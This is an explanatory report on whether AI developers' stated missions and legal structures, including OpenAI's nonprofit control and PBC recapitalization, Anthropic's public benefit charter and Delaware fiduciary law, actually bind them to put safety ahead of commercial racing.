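# Do the stated purposes of AI developers constrain what they do? Mission, legal form and the choice between safety and racing

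## What is a charter purpose, and which documents give it force?

A charter purpose is an aim that a company commits itself to, whether in its legal papers or in public statements. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have chosen unusually broad ones. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) all say they work for the benefit of humanity. Their wordings are similar but appear in different kinds of document. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quoted Google DeepMind's purpose from a web page, OpenAI's from the OpenAI Charter, and Anthropic's from its certificate of incorporation. The OpenAI Charter is a statement of principles that the company published in 2018, and a certificate of incorporation is the document that founders file with a US state to create a corporation.

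How far a stated purpose of benefiting humanity constrains a company depends on where the purpose appears, who can rewrite it, and who has the right to object when directors ignore it. A purpose stated only on a web page constrains the company very little, because the company can delete it and a court will rarely hear a complaint about it. The same statement in a certificate of incorporation can give somebody grounds for a lawsuit.

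### Why have a special purpose at all?

Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and most have no special purpose. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets a corporation pursue "any lawful business or purposes", and its certificate of incorporation need only say so. Every lawful activity then falls within the company's purposes "except for express limitations, if any". Founders who want a purpose to restrict their company therefore have to write an express limitation, because adding an aim to the usual wording does not by itself narrow what the company may do.

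AI founders went further because they expected the technology to be dangerous and the pursuit of profit to work against safety. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic wanted a legal design that would commit it to safety and still let investors make money. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Lévesque finds the same premise at all the leading developers, that AI matters too much to society to leave to corporate incentives, but concludes that they all resolve conflicts between money and mission in favour of money. Whether this strong conclusion is right depends on what the companies did in those conflicts, which the wording of their documents cannot show.

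### Directors, courts and the right to sue

A board of directors manages a corporation or oversees the executives who do. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the board. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with loyalty and care for the corporation and those it serves. Delaware's public guide to its corporate law explains that loyalty means acting in good faith for the corporation and not for oneself, while care means making informed decisions. Courts intervene over a lack of care only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. A company may put a clause in its certificate that frees directors from paying damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyal ones.

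Directors of an ordinary company must be loyal to its stockholders, according to the orthodox view set out in *Back to Basics* (2026) by Lori Will, a Vice Chancellor on Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes. The interests of employees, customers or the environment "can be a means, but not an end." She argues that a board would be accountable to no one if it could defend any decision by pointing to some group it had helped. This worry is stronger for a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity, since almost any decision about a popular product helps some people.

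Courts also give directors wide discretion under the business judgment rule. A judge will not second-guess an informed, good-faith decision by directors who have no personal stake in it, even if the decision turns out badly. A court will therefore defer to an AI developer's board that holds back a profitable model because it thinks caution will serve the company in the long run, and also to one that hears out its safety staff, disagrees and releases the model.

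In Delaware's account, a director's duty of loyalty begins with making sure the corporation acts consistently with its charter, which is lawyers' shorthand for the certificate of incorporation. (The OpenAI Charter is a different document.) A loyal director therefore has to respect a purpose written in the certificate, but not one that appears only on a web page.

Even a clear breach can't be enforced in court unless someone has standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. Shareholders can sue over a breach of directors' duties, but a member of the public who fears the company's products generally cannot. A nonprofit has no shareholders who could sue. OpenAI's *Certificate of Incorporation* (2015), for example, set up a "non-stock corporation". State law instead makes the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, the guardian of charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's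 *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general has a similar role, which extends to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California.

This guardianship covers charities, so a for-profit company does not come under it just by adopting a generous mission. An attorney general can reach OpenAI's business because a nonprofit controls it. Attorneys general also have limited staff and many other duties, and they can decide not to act.

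### The documents, from strongest to weakest

A company can write its purpose into seven kinds of document. In rough order of legal force, they are:

| Document | Who can change it | Who can complain of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation | Board and shareholders together, plus anyone whose consent the certificate requires | Shareholders; for a nonprofit, the attorney general |
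| Bylaws | Shareholders, and usually the board alone | Shareholders; for a nonprofit, the attorney general |
| Shareholder and investor contracts | The parties | The parties |
| Agreement with a regulator | The company and the regulator jointly | The regulator |
| Safety policy | The company | The attorney general, where a state statute covers the policy |
| Published charter | The company | Nobody, unless a stronger document adopts it |
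| Mission slogan | The company | Nobody, in most cases |

The certificate comes first because it creates the company. Lawyers call an act that goes against it *ultra vires*, beyond the company's powers. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a coalition that opposed OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control of its business, attacked the plan on that ground. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, however, founders can amend the certificate freely until the company receives its first payment for stock. After that, an amendment normally needs board approval and a shareholder vote, and the certificate can set stricter requirements.

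OpenAI's recapitalization shows how much the choice of document can matter. In October 2025 the company turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. The arm's previous operating agreement, a contract, had put the charitable mission first. *Not For Private Gain* warned that the new PBC's directors would have no duty to do the same unless its certificate of incorporation created one. The attorneys general of California and Delaware then made such a duty a condition of the change. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that the PBC's mission will be identical to the nonprofit's, and that its certificate obliges directors to consider only that mission on safety and security issues. On other matters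 they may also weigh shareholders' interests. The PBC cannot amend the article containing its mission without the nonprofit's written approval, and the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before approving. This allows time to object, but the memorandum gives the attorney general no veto.

Bylaws are internal rules on matters such as meetings, committees and officers. They cannot contradict the certificate, and many boards can amend them without anyone else's approval. Delaware's statute lets a company put any bylaw provision in the certificate instead, so founders who leave a safeguard in the bylaws have usually given it less protection than they could have.

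Contracts can bind tightly, but only for as long as the parties want them to. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General, the PBC and the nonprofit must sign a contract that gives the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) an effective right of approval over the PBC's safety and security actions. It is unclear who would complain if the PBC broke this contract. Not For Private Gain (2026) found that the same people sat on both boards, except for Zico Kolter, the committee's chair. It also noted that OpenAI had not published the contract's wording, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions count as "safety and security".

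An agreement with a regulator makes an outsider a party to the company's commitments. Disputes over the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent. In that respect it is harder to undo than a certificate, which a company's board and shareholders can often amend themselves. Its weakness is that enforcement depends on one office. If the attorney general loses interest, a citizen who thinks OpenAI has broken the agreement can complain but has no claim under it.

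In safety policies, or frameworks, developers explain how they will test models for dangerous abilities and what they will do about them. These policies were purely voluntary for years, but state laws now give some of them legal force. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers of the most powerful models to write, publish and follow a framework, and it protects employees who report violations to the attorney general. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, and only the attorney general can sue. New York's *Section 1427 Violations* follows the same pattern, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a law on safety frameworks.

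The sums are small for companies of this size. Lévesque cites revenue of $33.2 billion for Anthropic in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1 million every twelve minutes. The developer also still writes the text that the state enforces. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the California law and European rules, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain found the newer framework weaker than the older one. The newer framework omits the older one's commitment to stop further development when a model reaches critical capabilities in certain fields. If the comparison is right, OpenAI's stronger promises are in the older framework, which carries no penalty under the statute.

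A published charter has no force of its own, but a stronger document can give it some. The California Attorney General's memorandum commits the PBC to publish the OpenAI Charter and describes it as the principles the PBC "will use" to carry out its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice lists the PBC's use of those principles among the commitments it secured. Neither document defines what would count as failing to use them, which leaves the force of the Charter's most demanding promise, the assist clause, in doubt. Under that clause, OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building artificial general intelligence first, and would help it instead.

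Slogans have the least force. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share offering, but ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) notes that the words did not bind the company. A specific false statement to investors can be unlawful, but this slogan is too vague to be false.

### Three senses of "constrain"

People who argue about whether a purpose constrains a company often mean different things by "constrain". In the strictest sense, a purpose constrains when it forbids a decision, so that someone can stop directors who want to go ahead. The SSC's power to halt a model's release is a constraint in this sense, and it applies even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI's directors must also consider only the mission on safety questions. This rule prevents them from considering shareholders' profit, but it does not rule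 out any particular outcome, so directors who sincerely believe that a risky release serves humanity can approve it.

A purpose can also constrain shareholders, by making it harder for them to challenge directors who already want to act on the mission. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum. A public benefit purpose would have let them weigh the public's interest against the price.

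The permission matters most in cases like that one, where directors openly give up money. In everyday decisions, the business judgment rule already protects a cautious board that can connect its caution to the company's long-term value. The permission also does not restrain a board that would rather take the money. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its purpose gives the board "legal latitude". Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public, is firmer and states that the company is "required to balance" profit, the people it affects and its public benefit. But this duty attaches no weights to the three interests, so it leaves directors with much the same latitude.

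In the loosest sense, a purpose constrains a developer by shaping what staff and directors think they are there to do. OpenAI claims this kind of influence in *Our structure*, which states that the mission continues to "guide everything we do". A purpose may attract employees who care about it and give them something to quote in an argument with their managers. Even a slogan can have this effect, because no court is needed, but it is also the hardest effect to observe from outside. The California Attorney General tried to make some of this routine at OpenAI through a requirement that directors who sit on both boards take annual training on their duties to the mission.

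A mission's influence does not always favour caution. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that people in a Silicon Valley bubble "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". An engineer or director who believes this could read the mission as a reason to build faster.

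## What do AI developers say they exist to do?

The leading AI developers' stated purposes sound alike but differ slightly in wording, such as whether a company promises to "build" AI or to "ensure" that it does good.

OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." In its Charter, OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General, the mission appears in the certificates of incorporation of both the nonprofit and the public benefit corporation (PBC), which gives it legal force.

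Anthropic's purpose is also in its certificate. That purpose covers "advanced AI" in general, so it does not depend on a definition of AGI. It also refers to humanity's "long-term" benefit, which gives directors a reason to consider the interests of people not yet born.

Google DeepMind states its purpose only on a web page. Lévesque classes DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, as a traditional for-profit corporation. Google's mission, to organise the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful, dates from its early years as a search company.

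Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023 to understand the true nature of the universe. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, xAI also became a benefit corporation, Nevada's counterpart of the PBC, but gave up that status in May 2024. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, so xAI's managers now answer to a parent company with much wider aims.

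Meta, another ordinary for-profit company, has no special legal purpose for its AI work. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in July 2025 that Meta wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities and serves each user's own goals.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with a safe superintelligence as its only goal and product. The founders planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 to make AI systems more capable and easier to understand and customise.

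| Developer | Stated purpose | Document | Legal force | Is safety named? | Is anything ranked first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Certificates of the nonprofit and the PBC | Binds directors | No | The mission, on safety and security issues only |
| Anthropic | "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's "long-term benefit" | Certificate | Directors must balance it with other interests | No, but "responsible" | No |
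| Google DeepMind | "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Web page | None by itself | No, but "responsibly" | No |
| Alphabet (Google) | To organise the world's information | Company mission statement | None by itself | No | No |
| xAI | To understand the true nature of the universe | Launch statement, 2023 | None by itself | No | No |
| xAI, April 2023 to May 2024 | "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole" | Nevada corporate charter | Ended in May 2024 | No | No |
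| Meta | Personal superintelligence for everyone | Chief executive's letter, 2025 | None by itself | No | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | A safe superintelligence | Launch statement, 2024 | None by itself | Yes | Safety is to stay ahead of capabilities |
| Thinking Machines Lab | AI that people can understand and customise | Launch statement, 2025 | None by itself | No | No |

Safe Superintelligence is the only developer that names safety in its stated purpose, but that statement has no legal force. The two purposes that legally bind directors, OpenAI's and Anthropic's, do not contain the word "safe".

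### How OpenAI's wording changed

OpenAI has changed its stated purpose more than once. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, which Lévesque quotes, it said its goal was to develop digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". The 2018 Charter made a stronger commitment, to "ensure" that benefit rather than to take the approach most likely to produce it, though Lévesque treats the two wordings as identical.

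OpenAI's nonprofit also has to describe its mission every year in its tax return to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared the returns for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. He points out that the wording has some legal weight, because the IRS can use it to judge whether a nonprofit should keep its tax exemption.

In its tax return for 2016, OpenAI repeated the goal from its application and added that it was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans openly. It dropped the passage about openness in 2018 and the words "as a whole" in 2020. In 2021 it said it would develop and deploy safe AI itself, rather than help the world build it, and described its mission as building general-purpose AI that benefits humanity.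 In 2022 it added "safely" before "benefits".

In its return for 2024, OpenAI replaced the statement with the single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, which removed both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that "safely" had been in every earlier return. Willison's comparison shows it only in those for 2022 and 2023, but the older returns did mention "safe AI technology". The return for 2024 is therefore the first not to mention safety.

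### Why did "safely" disappear?

Gioino credits the discovery to Alnoor Ebrahim, in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the change in the return that became public in November 2025, a month after the recapitalization. He believes the edits "explicitly signal" that OpenAI now ranks profits above product safety. He also blames the attorneys general of California and Delaware for letting the board drop safety from its mission.

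OpenAI had explained the shorter wording before this criticism appeared. In a December 2024 post about its plans to restructure, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had "rephrased" its mission "to serve the same goal" when it created its for-profit arm in 2019.

The dates partly support OpenAI. The short sentence was already in the Charter in 2018, when the company had no products to sell, so OpenAI did not write it for the recapitalization. In the 2024 return, OpenAI brought its tax form into line with the mission it had already published.

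This does not explain why OpenAI added "safely" to its returns in 2022, four years after the Charter, and then removed it. Investors also saw a mission statement that included safety. The company agreement of Aestas (2023), an investment vehicle for OpenAI's business, gives the mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity."

Ebrahim's argument is stronger on money. The new sentence drops the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" without replacing it. By late 2024 that phrase no longer described OpenAI's position, because investors had just put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company restructured. Dropping the phrase may have made the tax return more accurate, but it also removed a promise that critics could have quoted against the company.

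The edit did not alter directors' duties, which come from the certificates, not the tax return. Ebrahim also objects that the boards are hard to hold to account for safety when the mission does not mention it. The Delaware Department of Justice partly answers this objection by describing the mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology". The state's attorney general could therefore argue that safety is part of the benefit OpenAI owes to humanity, but would not have to make that argument first if the mission sentence included "safely".

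### The principles of April 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The mission sentence stayed the same. In the Charter, OpenAI had worried mainly that competition would leave too little time for safety precautions, but Altman's main worry is that "a small handful of companies" will control superintelligence. His remedy is to put general AI into as many hands as possible.

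Altman discusses safety mostly under resilience. He argues that no laboratory can secure a good future alone and that society has to adapt to each new level of AI capability, though OpenAI must still make its systems safe. Under empowerment, he promises caution where the effects are uncertain and looser restrictions as evidence accumulates. He also expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This allows for a pause, but Altman does not specify what would trigger one.

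Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the new principles with the Charter, found no counterpart to the assist clause, and concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer project. That conclusion goes too far, because the PBC's commitments to California about the Charter still stand. But the company now gives the new principles more prominence than the Charter. OpenAI's (2026) June public policy agenda presents Altman's five principles as the ones that guide its work.

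Altman also uses the principles to defend business decisions that "look weird", such as buying huge amounts of computing power while revenue is relatively small. The Decoder, a technology news site, objected that his idea of decentralised power concerns who can use AGI, not how many companies supply it. On that definition, OpenAI could supply most of the world's AI and still claim to be spreading power.

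### What the words leave open

Unlike a company whose purpose is to build AI, one that has promised to ensure a good outcome can succeed even if it stops building, by helping someone else or perhaps by holding back. OpenAI says in its Charter that it will try to build AGI itself but will "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" to reach the same outcome. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) goes further, arguing that in some circumstances the mission might require OpenAI not to compete. Supporters of building can also quote the Charter, where OpenAI says it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough.

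OpenAI uses "ensure" and "develop" almost interchangeably when it states its mission. Its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter defending its restructuring plans, gives the mission as "ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity" and, a few pages later, as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". A director who followed the second version would have little reason to consider having OpenAI step aside.

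Anthropic's certificate is less flexible on this point because it treats developing AI as the public benefit itself. The company's directors could defend a pause as responsible development, but they would probably find it harder to defend leaving the field permanently, even if they believed that leaving would be better for humanity.

"All of humanity" is ambiguous too. It could mean that people should gain on balance, or that everyone should gain. If AI enriched most people but destroyed others' livelihoods, it could satisfy the first reading but not the second. The 2016 application's phrase "humanity as a whole" fits the first reading better. The Charter is closer to the second, with its commitment to use AGI "for the benefit of all" and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power".

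However, OpenAI tends to offer user counts as evidence of progress. Its 2025 letter cited more than 500 million people using ChatGPT, and its policy agenda adds that as many women as men use its tools and that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over. These figures show wide access, which is part of the mission. They leave out people who are harmed by the product without using it, such as victims of AI-assisted fraud, and they do not show whether users are better off.

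The companies' own boards make the first judgement about whether humanity has benefited. As Ebrahim notes, a PBC's board also decides which benefits and harms to report. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General requires its PBC to publish a report at least once a year showing progress towards its mission, but does not define progress. Altman wants key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes rather than by laboratories alone, but he names no such process in his principles. At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), who have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board, but the directors still judge whether humanity has benefited.

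Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use the word "responsibly", which is easier for a company to live up to than "safely" because it describes the company's conduct rather than the outcome. A developer could test a model thoroughly, consult outside experts, release it and still cause a disaster. Its directors could then plausibly claim to have acted responsibly, but they could hardly claim that the model had benefited humanity safely.

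The word "responsible" sets some limit, since a developer that skipped its tests altogether would struggle to call its conduct responsible. But neither company's stated purpose specifies which tests are enough or how much risk is acceptable. A critic would have to look for those details in industry practice or in the company's safety policy, which the company can rewrite.

### One mission, two opposite decisions

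OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, shows how little the mission alone determines what the company does. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released smaller versions in stages, then published the full model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it) in November. OpenAI made both decisions under the same Charter and mission.

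Either decision fits the Charter. Someone could defend the February decision by citing the promise to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity, or the November release by citing the promise of broadly distributed benefits. A defender of the release could add that outsiders cannot study a model, or prepare for its misuse, without access to it.

Altman now calls the original worry "misplaced", but he also credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing models step by step so that society can adjust. He can therefore present both the caution and the release as serving the mission. OpenAI's estimate of the danger changed between February and November. The mission does not specify how much danger should stop a release, or whether the company should have to show that a model is safe before releasing it, rather than critics having to show that it is unsafe.

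## What does each legal form require of directors?

OpenAI's mission did not settle whether to release GPT-2, so the people in charge had to decide. Directors' legal duties in such a case depend on their organisation's legal form, so the directors of two developers with identical published missions can owe loyalty to different people. AI developers have used four forms: the ordinary for-profit corporation, the nonprofit, the capped-profit company that OpenAI ran from 2019 to 2025, and the public benefit corporation (PBC).

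### The ordinary corporation

Alphabet and Meta are ordinary business corporations, so their directors work for the stockholders. The best-known statement of that duty comes from *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919). Henry Ford wanted to keep most of the company's profits in the business, and the Dodge brothers, who were minority shareholders, sued for a larger dividend. The Michigan Supreme Court wrote that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered the company to pay the dividend.

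The outcome left directors more discretion than that sentence suggests. The court refused to stop Ford's expansion plans because, according to Casebriefs' *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, judges will not interfere with decisions that belong to directors' business judgment. Rhee (2023) calls the famous sentence a gratuitous remark. Ford also had a commercial reason to keep the cash. According to Roe (2021), the company had a highly profitable monopoly and needed money for the River Rouge factory it had just begun to build. Henry Ford hurt his case by talking about spreading the benefits of industry when he could have talked about returns.

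In the Delaware case *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), two controlling stockholders were similarly open about not wanting to make more money from their company. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a website of mostly free classified advertisements. eBay owned 28.4% of the shares and had started a competing site. The two men responded with measures that included a takeover defence, which stopped eBay from selling its shares as a single block. They argued that they were protecting craigslist's public-service culture from whoever might buy control after their deaths.

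The judge struck down the defence. He said he admired the two men's wish to serve communities, but they had chosen a for-profit form and taken eBay's money, so they had to promote the company's value for its stockholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. He added that nobody could have objected if they had been the only stockholders affected. A founder who wants to put humanity ahead of profit in an ordinary corporation is therefore safest before it takes outside investment, which AI developers usually do very early.

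The case has limits, though, because judges examine takeover defences more strictly than everyday decisions. The judge explained that, for everyday decisions, the court does not question rational judgments that higher wages, a charitable gift or a particular company culture will eventually benefit stockholders. He didn't order craigslist to charge for its advertisements, and he accepted that free listings might be good business.

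Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that this leaves safety-minded directors of an ordinary company with little legal risk. They can say that unsafe AI is bad for business because it invites lawsuits, bad publicity and regulators. A stockholder who disagrees has to prove bad faith or a decision so irrational that it wasted the company's assets. Start-ups can also ask investors to promise in advance not to bring certain claims, though this does not cover deliberate disloyalty. Venture capitalists rarely sue founders anyway, because a reputation for doing so would lose them future deals.

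The argument about reputation is weaker for a company listed on a stock exchange, where many stockholders will never need a founder's goodwill. Directors also lose most of their discretion once they decide to sell the company for cash, because the current stockholders will then have no long-term interest that caution could protect. Short of such a sale, the law mostly punishes directors who admit that they are permanently giving up stockholders' money, so directors can easily be cautious but find it hard to be frank about their reasons.

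### The nonprofit

A nonprofit has no stockholders. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes summaries of US law, says that directors of a charity owe their duties "to the charity's purposes rather than to a specific person or persons" (quoted in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law*). They must act in good faith and do what they believe is best for the charity in light of those purposes. Money matters only as a means to those purposes, so a nonprofit AI laboratory could count lost revenue as a reason against delaying a model, but only because the revenue would have paid for more work on the mission.

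This duty is stricter than the duty to stockholders in one respect, because directors cannot sacrifice the purpose for somebody's profit. It still depends on what directors believe, and a broad purpose allows many beliefs about how to serve it. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries*, quote OpenAI's original legal purpose as the research, development and distribution of AI technology that "will benefit the public". Like the mission in the GPT-2 case, those words could support either holding back a model or distributing it.

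Directors can look beyond the wording of the articles to interpret them. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, notes that courts in California and Delaware may consider outside evidence when they decide whether an organisation has kept to its articles. He cites a 2019 podcast in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the company's "goal isn't to be the ones to build it". A remark like that could count against directors who later treated being first as the purpose itself.

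The law also bars a US charity from distributing its profits to founders, directors or investors, though the charity may pay reasonable salaries and earn more than it spends. This removes one temptation to rush a product. But it also means the charity cannot raise money by selling shares or attract engineers with stock options, a serious handicap in a field where computing costs billions of dollars.

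A charity can overcome this handicap by owning a business. Aprill and colleagues describe a 2004 ruling by the US tax authorities on a teacher-training venture that a university and a video company owned equally. The university did not control the venture's board, but it kept the sole right to approve the curriculum, materials and instructors. The authorities concluded that the venture served the university's educational purpose and did not endanger its tax exemption. If a charity keeps control of a partnership, a federal appeals court has said it will presume that the partnership's activities mainly further the charity's purpose.

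The business can then raise money from investors and pay them profits, while the charity's directors must still use their control to serve the charity's purpose. Aprill and colleagues warn that even the most careful structure achieves nothing if the board members do not carry out their duties. The directors have the power to stop the business, but they must be willing to use it against people with billions of dollars at stake.

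### The capped-profit company

OpenAI built a structure of this kind in March 2019. It expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and wrote that "no pre-existing legal structure we know of strikes the right balance" between raising capital and serving the mission. It created a limited partnership in which investors and employees held the economic stakes and the nonprofit's board had control (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI later added a limited liability company (LLC), in which Microsoft took a minority stake.

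These forms suited OpenAI because they let a company's owners largely decide what duties its managers have. Delaware lets the owners of an LLC expand, restrict or abolish fiduciary duties in the operating agreement, the contract that governs the company. OpenAI used this freedom to put its mission first. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter came before their financial stakes.

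In the LLC's operating agreement, OpenAI told investors that they could lose their whole contribution, that the company "may never make a profit" and that it had no obligation to make one. It advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". In the agreement for Aestas, the related investment vehicle, OpenAI also reserved the right to put all its cash flow back into research. The Dodge brothers had won a dividend from Ford because they were owed loyalty as stockholders, an argument that OpenAI's investors had agreed to give up before they invested.

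Two further rules limited conflicts of interest on the board. Only a minority of its members could hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time. Only members without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

#### How the cap worked

OpenAI capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated at the time. If that stake returned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $500 million.

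A cap that high does little to make investors more patient. Suppose a careful plan would turn the $10 million into $200 million and a rushed plan would turn it into $600 million. The investor gains $400 million from rushing, with or without the cap. If the plans would instead return $1 billion and $3 billion, an uncapped investor gains $2 billion from rushing, while a capped one gains nothing. The cap affects the choice only when the company is already very successful, and many decisions about safety come long before that.

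According to Fortune (2019), later investors had different caps, which OpenAI expected to be lower. Weiss cites a rumoured cap of 20 times Microsoft's first $1 billion, or $20 billion. The caps may well have begun to matter by 2024, when investors in a funding round reportedly wanted OpenAI to remove them. Weiss takes this as a sign that the caps were low enough to affect some investors.

Lower caps can have odd effects. Weiss shows this with an imaginary company worth $100 million that two people own equally. Its managers propose a safety feature with an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million. On average the feature adds $5 million, or $2.5 million for each owner. The table shows what one owner would expect under different caps.

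| Cap on the owner's payout | Payout if value falls | Payout if value rises | Average payout | Change from not adding the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | None |
| $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | $47.5 million | $2.5 million less |
| $500 million | $45 million | $60 million | $52.5 million | $2.5 million more |

The owner behaves like any other investor under the $500 million cap. Under the $50 million cap, the owner bears the losses but gets none of the gains, and so has a financial reason to oppose a safety feature that would benefit both the company and the public.

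By the same arithmetic, a cap can also encourage caution. Suppose the managers propose a reckless release instead, with an even chance of making the company worth $160 million or $60 million. An uncapped owner would expect to gain $5 million. An owner with a $50 million cap would receive either $50 million or $30 million, and would expect to lose $10 million. A cap close to what investors expect to earn discourages gambles of every kind, including investments in safety that might not pay off.

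The profit cap also has no effect on investors who want something other than profit. Deals that included corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023, according to figures Weiss cites. Many such investors care more about early access to technology than about profit. Microsoft, for example, could use OpenAI's models in its own products however low its cap was. The contractual duty to the mission was the stronger part of OpenAI's design because it applied to every investor at every level of profit.

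### The public benefit corporation

A PBC is a for-profit company with stockholders, and Delaware's ordinary corporate law applies to it except where special rules replace that law. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the company to name one or more specific public benefits in its certificate. A benefit can be a good effect on people other than stockholders or a reduction in bad effects, so a developer could name preventing AI accidents as its only public benefit.

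The directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the certificate. Section 365 repeats this duty but makes it very easy to satisfy. Directors meet it if they informed themselves, had no personal stake in the decision, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

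Section 365 also protects directors in other ways. They owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, so an AI developer's directors owe nothing directly to humanity even if its certificate names humanity's benefit. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over balancing. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a failure to balance by directors without a conflict does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under a clause that frees them from damages. With such a clause, they would usually pay no damages, although a court could still order them to change course if a stockholder with a large enough stake sued.

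Section 366 also requires the company to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must give the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts about the results and an assessment of success. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require that. The board chooses the objectives and the standards, so a developer could set a target of training 10,000 people in AI safety, meet it, and report success without mentioning a model that failed its tests.

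The directors of a PBC can put safety first because stockholders' financial interests are only one of the three interests they balance. They could say openly, as Newmark and Buckmaster did about craigslist, that they would rather serve the public than earn more, without having to pretend that this would earn more later.

The rules seldom compel such a choice because they assign no weights to the three interests. One board could treat a 1% risk of serious harm as decisive and another could accept it for a large contract, and both would have balanced the interests. A stockholder who challenged the second board would have to show that no sensible person could agree with its decision. This would be especially hard in a race between developers. If three rivals had just released similar models with similar faults, the directors could cite those releases as evidence that sensible people agreed with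 them.

A company can write a stricter rule into its certificate, as OpenAI has since done for safety questions.

### One failed test under four legal forms

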